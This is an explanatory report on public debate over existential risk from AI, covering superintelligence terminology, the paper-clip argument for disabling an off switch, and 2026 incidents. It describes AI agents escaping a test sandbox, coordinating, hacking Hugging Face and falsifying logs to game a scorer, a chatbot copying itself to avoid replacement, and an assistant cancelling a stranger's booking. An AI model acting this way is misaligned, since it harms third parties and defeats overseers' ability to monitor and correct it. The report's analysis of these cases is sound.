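# Public talk of existential risk from AI, and whether fear of superintelligence should drive demands for guardrails

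## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or drastically and permanently damage humanity's prospects. In most accounts, the danger arises when the makers of a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, can no longer control it. For a long time the idea was discussed mainly by novelists, mathematicians and philosophers, but politicians, researchers and campaigners now cite it as a main reason for oversight of AI companies. Critics, many of whom also want oversight, object that the danger is speculative, that the warnings serve the interests of the companies that issue them, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

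### From philosophy to the front pages

The fear that machines will take control is older than the computer. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world", and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later writers relied on. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", but he did not ask anyone to act on it.

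Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case for this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The magazine New Humanist notes that people often cite the book as an early wake-up call. By 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had all voiced concern in public. Hawking argued that superintelligence is possible because no physical law prevents particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain, but this gives no reason to expect it soon. At the time, few people outside the field had used anything that made the subject feel close.

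OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a very large number of people had asked it questions and read its fluent answers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to halt advanced AI training until regulators could catch up. Musk was among the signatories.

The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy non-profit, hosts it. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. Over 100 professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,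 then the two most-cited computer scientists. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signatories from outside the field included Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the congressman Ted Lieu and the musician Grimes.

The sentence is so short that it includes no probability, no date, no explanation of how AI might kill everyone, and no call for a particular law. Someone who wanted to stop the training of large models could therefore sign it alongside someone who was about to train one. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Press coverage focused on the technology executives who had signed, and within days commentators were asking whether the statement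 was public relations or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which firms shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them.

A more definite statement followed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute and hundreds of public figures, including five Nobel laureates, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. By September the subject was back on front pages, as a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

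### What the words cover

Existential risk covers human extinction and other permanent catastrophes for humanity, whether sudden or gradual. A virus engineered with AI's help that killed everyone would count. So would a worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, even though most people would live through it. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The Statement on AI Risk mentions only extinction, the narrower and more frightening case, as does much of the public argument.

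Present-day harms are the damage AI systems already do. Examples include deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and face-recognition errors that lead police to arrest the wrong person. New Humanist reports that critics of doomsday talk point to jobs lost through automation and to the technology's environmental impact. Present-day harms and existential risk can overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was a present-day harm because it damaged a real company. It was also a small case of AI systems acting outside their makers' control, and the existential warnings are about larger cases of the same thing.

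Guardrails are limits on building and using AI, whether or not a law stands behind them. The European Union's AI Act is a binding one: it sets rules for companies and concentrates on high-risk uses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the four layers of control in it:

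- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

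The term "guardrails" covers an annual audit as well as a ban on superintelligence, so two people can both tell a pollster that they favour guardrails while wanting very different policies.

Framing means choosing what to emphasize in an account of a problem, such as its cause, its victims, who is responsible and what should be done. One newspaper could report the Hugging Face affair as a company running a badly sealed test, with another company as the victim and a security standard as the remedy. Another could report that machines had worked together to escape human control, with all of humanity as the next victim and a halt to development as the remedy. Every sentence in both reports could be true. A name can also frame a subject, and the United States government has been using one that way since September 2026.

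### "Superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence"

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skills. This definition leaves open how the system came to exist and what it would try to do.

Other writers define superintelligence differently. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* ranks it above both today's single-task systems and artificial general intelligence (AI that equals humans), and requires it to surpass people in "every single domain". A machine that beat humans at everything except comedy would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. New Humanist describes superintelligence as a system that keeps improving itself until humans are insignificant by comparison. This makes Good's intelligence explosion part of the definition,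 although whether such runaway improvement would happen is part of the dispute.

These uses of the term differ in degree but refer to roughly the same imagined machine. The Trump administration differs from all of them in using the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* traces this use to Trump's speech at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, in which he proposed that the United States drop "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term before the Security Council a day later. On 29 September Trump signed the order that made it official, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

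The order's full text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms. Its third section defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers machine-based systems that, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition sets no threshold of ability, so on a plain reading it includes software that recommends films.

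*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), in the trade publication Defense One, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The old and new senses differ in connotation as well as scope, since Bostrom used the word to discuss a danger and the order uses it to convey "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hindustan Times reports that the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, which many Americans associate with higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

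The order has little immediate legal effect because, as Arnold & Porter point out, it changes no statute, puts no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. But on 8 October Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who still uses the old name as "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the new name mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

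Another clause could have a larger effect. It gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new statutory definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress can enact. If Congress enacted a broader or narrower definition than the present one, every law that relies on the term could cover different products. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that even without an act of Congress, federal documents may diverge from state laws, company compliance programmes and international standards, because those still say "AI".

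The argument about extinction has a more basic problem with the term. "America already has superintelligence" is true by definition in the order's sense, but in the researchers' sense it is a startling claim. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) rejects that claim, putting the latest models nowhere near the level that experts describe, and warns that the new name will confuse people for that reason. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A reader who had learned the word from a federal website could think that Congress was considering a ban on all AI. The White House accord adds another sense, because it has Super Intelligence in its title while its commitments concern frontier models, the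 most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That class is much smaller than the order's and, unlike Bostrom's, already has members. Spelling helps somewhat in writing, though not in speech, since researchers usually write one word in lower case and the administration writes two with capitals.

### Three questions that run together

Even people who agree on the terms often argue past one another, because a single sentence about AI and extinction can address up to three questions: whether the risk is real, whether it is a good reason to demand oversight, and how talking about it affects other problems.

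The reactions to the Statement on AI Risk show how easily people confuse these three questions. Critics, some of them at Human Rights Watch, argued that scientists should attend to AI's known risks instead of distracting people with speculative future ones. Calling the risks speculative is a claim about whether the danger is real, while calling them distracting is a claim about attention that could be true even if the danger were real. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected to hearing the warning from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Her objection bears on how far to trust the people giving the warning, but doesn't settle any of the three questions. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, replied to the worry about distraction that societies can manage several risks at once, "yes/and" instead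 of "either/or". His answer concerns only attention, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

Whether the risk is real depends on what machines could become able to do and whether people could stop them. Estimates of its probability vary widely, and people in the field call a person's estimate their p(doom). New Humanist cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median answer was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, will kill or permanently disempower humanity within 100 years. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity below that of an asteroid strike.

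A person's p(doom) does not determine their view on oversight. Someone may accept the 5 per cent and still think it a poor basis for law, perhaps because nobody knows how to write a safety standard for a machine that does not exist yet, or because frightened legislatures make bad law. The New Humanist article raises the second objection, arguing that democracies acting out of fear adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Someone else may put the chance at one in a thousand and think that is enough reason to act, much as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. A third person could think the risk is real but want the same rules for other reasons, such as fraud or hacking.

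The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present-day harms, or action on them. Whether it is true depends on how newspapers, voters and legislators respond to talk of existential risk. Surveys, experiments and records of bills can help to show this, but computer science mostly cannot. Even a well-founded warning could distract from present-day harms, and a mistaken one could have the opposite effect if it got politicians interested in AI and they went on to deal with deepfakes.

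This report is about the case for AI oversight and the effect of public talk of existential risk. It discusses whether the risk is real only where an argument about one of those depends on it, as happens when anyone asks what sort of machine the warnings are about.

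## Self-aware machines, goal-pursuing machines, and what the risk argument needs

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to stop its operators from shutting it down. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* notes that some of the scenarios AI researchers propose are reminiscent of such films. In these scenarios, an AI develops consciousness, wants to be rid of humans, and finds a way to wipe them out, perhaps by hacking nuclear weapons or developing a virus.

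In this story, becoming conscious gives the machine wishes of its own, chiefly for freedom, and it attacks its makers because they stand in the way. Anyone who thinks a computer could never be conscious therefore has no reason to worry about this scenario.

Safety researchers base their argument on a machine's pursuit of goals, not its self-awareness, as even a hostile summary shows. Richard Seymour, a writer on the radical left, sets out the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) before attacking it. In this view, which goes back to Bostrom, a machine can become very capable without acquiring ethical goals. During training it may pick up a goal that its designers did not intend. If it can plan, it then has a reason to hide that goal until it can act on it, and after that to copy itself onto other computers and take control of laboratories, weapons or money.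 People die or lose control because they are in the way. The argument is the same whether or not the system is conscious, and it does not require the system to resent anyone or long for freedom.

A December 2026 column on TechCentral.ie, by a writer sceptical of most predictions of doom, distinguishes a conscious AI from a competent one. The columnist points out that the pioneers who fear the future are worried about machines that could do great harm because they take no interest in humans, rather than machines that hate humans.

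### The paper clip factory

Bostrom's best-known illustration of the goal-pursuing machine is deliberately absurd. As O'Connell (2026) retells it in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to maximise its production of paper clips, and the AI turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips or the machinery for making them. O'Connell, who spent months listening to AI pessimists for a book, never believed this scenario, but it is still a convenient way to show two ideas.

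The company wanted clips it could sell, made legally and without hurting anyone, but it asked for as many clips as possible. Misalignment is this kind of mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the goal its makers or users had in mind. Making the system more intelligent does not remove the mismatch. A superintelligent system could know exactly what the company meant, but if it ranks its plans only by the number of clips they yield, it would use that knowledge just to make more clips.

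Small-scale misalignment already happens. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. It did what he had asked, but in a way that most people would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

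Unlike the gym assistant, the paper clip machine has a use for money and for protection against its owner. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give a capable agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The machine has reason to acquire money, which buys steel, and computing power, which improves its plans. It can also have reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the machine estimates that it will make 100 million clips if it keeps running, but that there is a one in ten chance the company will switch it off before it has made any. Leaving the switch alone then yields 90 million clips on average. If disabling the switch takes effort that could have gone into making one million clips, disabling it yields 99 million, so a machine that ranks plans by expected clips will disable it.

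Fear plays no part in this sum, and it comes out the same for postage stamps or doses of vaccine. Machines with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same few things: resources, continued operation, and protection against anyone who might change their goal. (A machine reprogrammed to make staples would make fewer clips.)

The example also shows where the argument can fail. If disabling the switch reduced output by more than ten million clips, the machine would leave it alone. If the company had ordered a thousand clips, the machine would finish within minutes and gain almost nothing by disabling the switch. And if its goal gave enough weight to obeying the company, disabling the switch would count as a loss. So the argument needs a system that has an open-ended goal, plans far enough ahead for its own shutdown to matter, can prevent that shutdown, and has nothing in its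 goal that weighs heavily against doing so.

The clip example supports the modest claim that power would be useful for almost any goal. An argument about extinction needs the much bolder claim that a real system will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A company may find it useful to own the whole street, for example, and still never try to buy it. Philosophers dispute whether the usefulness of power is enough to establish the bolder claim.

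The difference between self-aware and goal-pursuing machines matters for journalism too. An invented headline in the *Terminator* tradition might read "AI wakes up and turns on humanity". Rewritten for a goal-pursuing machine, it might read "Delivery firm's AI disables its own off switch after managers tell it to maximise parcels". The first headline leaves readers little to ask except when the awakening will happen. The second is duller, but readers can ask who gave the order, why the system had access to its own off switch, and whether anyone had tested it on a less important job first.

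### Where the awakening machine comes from

People readily see minds in things. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched simple shapes move around a screen and described a scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this habit, including how people apply it to large language models. One explanation it discusses is evolutionary. Mistaking a bush for a predator wastes a little time, but missing a real predator may be fatal, so natural selection would have favoured minds that detect too many agents rather than too few.

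Language makes the pull stronger. Until recently only people could keep up a long, varied conversation, so fluent answers strongly suggest a person behind them. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Grammar may contribute too, since the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of Sora, a program that generates videos and does not communicate in language. Nobody who asks Sora for a clip, she points out, worries that it will fight to stay switched on until the clip is done.

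According to Freire and colleagues, decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI systems as near-human or superhuman minds, and such stories spread easily because people readily remember and repeat explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the AI industry has capitalised on this history of stories about intelligent machines. Not all of the stories are about a machine becoming self-aware, though. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it because, by its own account, they would endanger the mission. That is close to the reasoning of the paper clip machine, whether or not HAL is self-aware.

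Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and their colleagues argue that stories about AI matter because they form the backdrop against which people develop the technology, and that they often don't match what it can do. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) builds on that work with interviews from the summer of 2020, in which 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics discussed which stories dominate and which are missing. The interviewees described stories at two extremes. The hopeful ones were either too optimistic or treated AI as a kind of magic. The frightening ones were about a superintelligent takeover, which Chubb and colleagues label "existentially spectacular", or about threats to an individual's livelihood and safety. All the interviewees thought this polarisation unhelpful, and they blamed it on media, science-fiction writers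 and technology companies competing for attention. They said that stories about everyday uses, such as care for the elderly, were missing.

This is thin evidence about the public. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. The overview of anthropomorphism is a selective review, so it can explain why people might find the awakening machine convincing, but it doesn't measure how many do.

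Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, come closer. They surveyed representative samples of American adults, 3,500 people in all, once in 2021 and twice in 2023. In 2023 one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, that is, able to have good and bad experiences. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. Compared with 2021, people saw more of a mind in AI, felt more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it. Sixty-nine per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

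If the paper clip argument is right, people who want to ban sentient AI because they think it is dangerous are asking for the wrong ban, since it would still allow a factory system that experiences nothing. But the survey doesn't show that this is their reason. Some may be concerned about the AI's own welfare, as 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. The gap between 69 and 63 per cent is also small enough that the wording could explain it. The answers date from 2023, before most people had encountered an AI agent, and it is unclear whether respondents got their ideas from films, the news or chatbots.

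### Does a machine need an urge to survive?

Skynet and the paper clip machine both resist shutdown, and Yann LeCun thinks fear of AI goes wrong in expecting this resistance. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. In a later social-media post, he separated that impulse from intelligence altogether, arguing that orangutans are clever but not social and have no drive to dominate. He added that politicians often have staff who are smarter than they are but still take orders. LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, also blames much of the confusion about AI on people's tendency to anthropomorphise systems that reproduce some human functions, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reports.

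This is a strong objection to the scenario in which a machine becomes conscious and wants to be free. Humans dislike captivity because of how they evolved, and it is hard to see why a program would start to dislike it just by becoming conscious.

This objection is much weaker against the goal-pursuing machine, which was never assumed to have a survival instinct. When Quanta Magazine asked Geoffrey Hinton whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has one, he gave the standard reply that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Domination can also be a means to an end. Even among animals, it is often a way of getting food or mates, and an agent could seek control over others because control is useful, without enjoying it.

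Mitchell finds this reply too quick. Someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources to make sure that nobody can stop them, so she thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. The clip arithmetic suggests an answer to her. Fetching coffee is a small task with an obvious end, and the person fetching it cares about many other things, including staying out of prison. But this answer means conceding that convergence is a danger only with some goals and some kinds of agent, so anyone who warns of it has to show that AI companies are likely to build that kind.

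Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, objects on different grounds. He belongs to a school of thought that takes living things as the model of autonomy. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so everything it does matters to it. Di Paolo says a machine would need a similarly precarious body to care about its survival, and survival would then have to be its core goal, ahead of any task. Such a machine might well refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. Di Paolo may be right about what caring is, but the paper clip machine does not care about anything in his sense, and its calculation still leads it to disable the switch.

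Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that there are early signs of today's models deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves, but some of the best-known examples look weaker on inspection. In July 2025, Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that learned researchers were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He took this to show that it really did not want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine reviewed the records of the test, which the evaluation group Apollo Research had run. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They had then given it a company email explaining that its replacement would not share this goal, and had spelled out how it might copy itself.

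Because the chatbot was prompted so heavily, the test can't show that systems develop single-minded goals on their own. It fits Hinton's actual argument better than his anecdote, because the researchers supplied a goal and the chatbot treated its own survival as a means to it, although it had a strong hint about how to survive. Sceptics say instead that the chatbot was playing a part. In comments at the newsletter Human Progress, one writer argues that a model which sometimes acts to prevent its own shutdown is not always indifferent to it. The other replies that this is role-play, and no more a desire for self-preservation than a love letter from ChatGPT is love. That seems a fair point about desire, but Mitchell, who also thinks the systems are role-playing, adds that a system with access to your bank account could still have catastrophic effects.

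### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay concluded that AI systems showed no evidence of having developed their own goals. The attack on Hugging Face came three months later, and nobody had staged it to test whether a machine would misbehave in that way.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and it intended each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and organised themselves into teams. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated the incident and published their findings in August.

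Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about their test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. METR concluded that the agents mostly did not want to steal the answers to the test. They had already found a general way to work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method.

Consciousness isn't needed to explain any of this. OpenAI wanted agents that could solve the problems, but the agents pursued a passing mark and broke into another company as a means to it. Miessler (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, therefore called the affair a real instance of Bostrom's scenario. Others thought this went too far. ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a distinction between misaligned means and misaligned ends. On this view, the agents had only the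 goal they were given but used forbidden means to pursue it, so the attack was reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the score should measure. It would not follow that such systems will preserve themselves, resist correction and gather resources.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry stresses the same gap. He sees no evidence that the agents resisted shutdown, and the attack ended when Hugging Face's security team stepped in. He compares such systems to a chess engine, which pursues checkmate single-mindedly but only within the game. The comparison fits the agents' response to shutdown but fits their other behavior poorly, because they did leave the game. They sought information, access, allies and concealment, which are useful for many goals, though nobody had told them to.

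Some of METR's findings fit neither Skynet nor the paper clip machine. Several agents volunteered for risky experiments on behalf of the group and ended their own runs early as a result. A machine with a survival instinct would be unlikely to do that, and so would a machine that cared only about its own assigned task. Agents also often helped one another when their own task gained nothing from it. They may have learned to cooperate in training or copied the habit from human writing, but the investigation does not settle this. Either way, the claim that they wanted only to finish their assigned task is too simple.

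One of the investigators, in a personal assessment, judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This judgment relies on a forecast that the next jump in scale, ambition and deceptiveness will resemble the last one. Some agents did try to falsify the records of their own actions. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but people rely on the same kind of records to find out what agents have done. The case does not show an agent pursuing a lasting goal beyond the test, planning to gain power over people, or fighting its operators once they had noticed. An argument that ends in extinction needs all three, and for now only theory supports them.

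### Whose purposes?

Seymour thinks the theory makes an illegitimate move at this point. He argues in Jacobin that a large language model is a fixed function that runs when someone uses it. It has no inner life, does not persist between uses, and has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe it as having goals because the description predicts its behaviour well in tests. But in his view, such a "goal" is only a name for a regular pattern in the output and cannot cause anything, yet the risk argument treats it as able to generate further goals, such as self-preservation and the control of resources.

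Seymour also objects on political grounds to ascribing human agency to machines. In a passage that The Nation quotes, he calls this "tech fetishism" because it hides the fact that "the goals, the purposes embodied in any technology, are human purposes". Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* traces this old Marxist idea to the philosopher Georg Lukács, who wrote that under capitalism people experience their own labour as an alien thing that controls them. The article suggests that superhuman machines are the purest case of this. Mitchell makes a related point in Quanta Magazine, borrowing from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. In the real world, she says, large corporations pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences, and she thinks people have modelled their AI fantasies on them.

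Seymour reads the Hugging Face incident in the same way. As Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises him, OpenAI connected its models to tools that let them act online and loosened the safety restrictions to test them, and the programs then did what people had set them up to do rather than rebelling.

Seymour is right that nothing rebelled, but this counts only against the argument about machines becoming self-aware. The argument about goal-pursuing machines needs only the kind of goal he already grants them. A thermostat has no inner life, and it still heats the room. A system's danger depends on whether it stops when something blocks it or tries other routes until one works. If it reliably tries other routes, something inside it is causing that pattern, whether or not "goal" is the best word for it. The agents' lack of persistence is also less reassuring than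 it sounds. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents discovered they could leave messages for future agents, so a project could outlast any single run even though no individual agent did.

OpenAI had set the programs up to break into software, but not into Hugging Face, so they also did not quite do what people had set them up to do. If every purpose in a technology is a human purpose, it is hard to say whose purpose that attack served. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the wider criticism that many writers on Seymour's side of politics think language models merely predict plausible words, and that this settles what AI can do, now or later. Predicting words is how the models produce output, but that puts no obvious limit on what the output can accomplish once someone connects it to a computer.

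The term "agentic tool", from Freire and colleagues, captures most of what each side has right. An agentic tool can pursue specified goals and act with some autonomy, but people still design its objectives, its limits and the conditions of its use. The term does not imply humanlike intentions or moral responsibility. It fits the Hugging Face agents well, because they chose their route in some practical sense, while OpenAI chose to run the test, loosened the restrictions and failed to seal the environment.

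Two parts of Seymour's objection still hold after the reply. A pattern of behavior seen in tests is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave in untested situations, and calling the pattern a goal can make the evidence look stronger than it is. His complaint about hidden human purposes also applies to some accurate reporting. A headline such as "AI agents escape and attack company" leaves out OpenAI, which was running the test. Studying the machines can't settle Seymour's further charge that the people who issue the warnings profit from them.

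## Who delivers the warnings, and what they stand to gain

Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity also build it. They have seen systems that outsiders have not, which is a reason to listen, though caution is warranted because many also own shares in AI companies. In September 2026, one of them drew a week of headlines, which revived most of the old suspicions about motive.

### One week in September

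Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next evening.

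Coxon was reporting what other people think, and one of them publicly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into preventing misalignment) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was over 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also reports his statements that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Coxon told CNN that current models could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure.

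On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, the fullest English account of his answer, Hinton said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent, and that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, repeated this to him, and when he said yes, she replied "Wow... oh my God". Newsnight's post about the interview, which appears in NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026), opens with that exchange.

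Within about a day, a Nobel laureate had backed one employee's estimate. But the presenter's question had included Hubinger's 10 per cent figure, so the two men's answers are not fully independent estimates. More researchers joined in the next day. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

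On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since roughly that summer, and that agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had assigned them. He worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction, but he expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

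Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

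Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. The agreement was broad partly because "pacing" commits them to little. Altman explained that it did not mean stopping, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's three words endorse no particular policy. President Trump rejected a significant slowdown, saying that critics were describing scenarios that "won't happen" and that China might overtake the United States.

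### Why an old claim had new force

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, found it odd that a junior researcher had started this public discussion with claims that were not new. Bostrom's book was 12 years old, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Ball suggested that Coxon's posts may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

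Warnings from inside the companies were not new either. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Jon Benton left Anthropic about a week before Coxon, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". But unlike "kill us all", terms such as "underinvesting" and "governance tools" need explaining.

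Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares, which employees don't own until they have stayed six months, by leaving after four. His story therefore had a single person, a sacrifice and an accusation, which joint statements usually lack.

The timing helped too. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) presents the resignation alongside the July attack on Hugging Face and a Reuters report from the previous weekend that OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website and used it to cheat in tests. By September 2026, readers could look up a small example of a machine slipping out of its makers' control, something Bostrom's readers had to imagine in 2014. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, offers a simpler explanation. She says such claims always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears. That fits the coverage of Coxon, but it doesn't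 explain why Benton got so much less attention for a safety warning from the same company. The wording and the sacrifice may account for the difference, though one episode isn't enough to separate their effects.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

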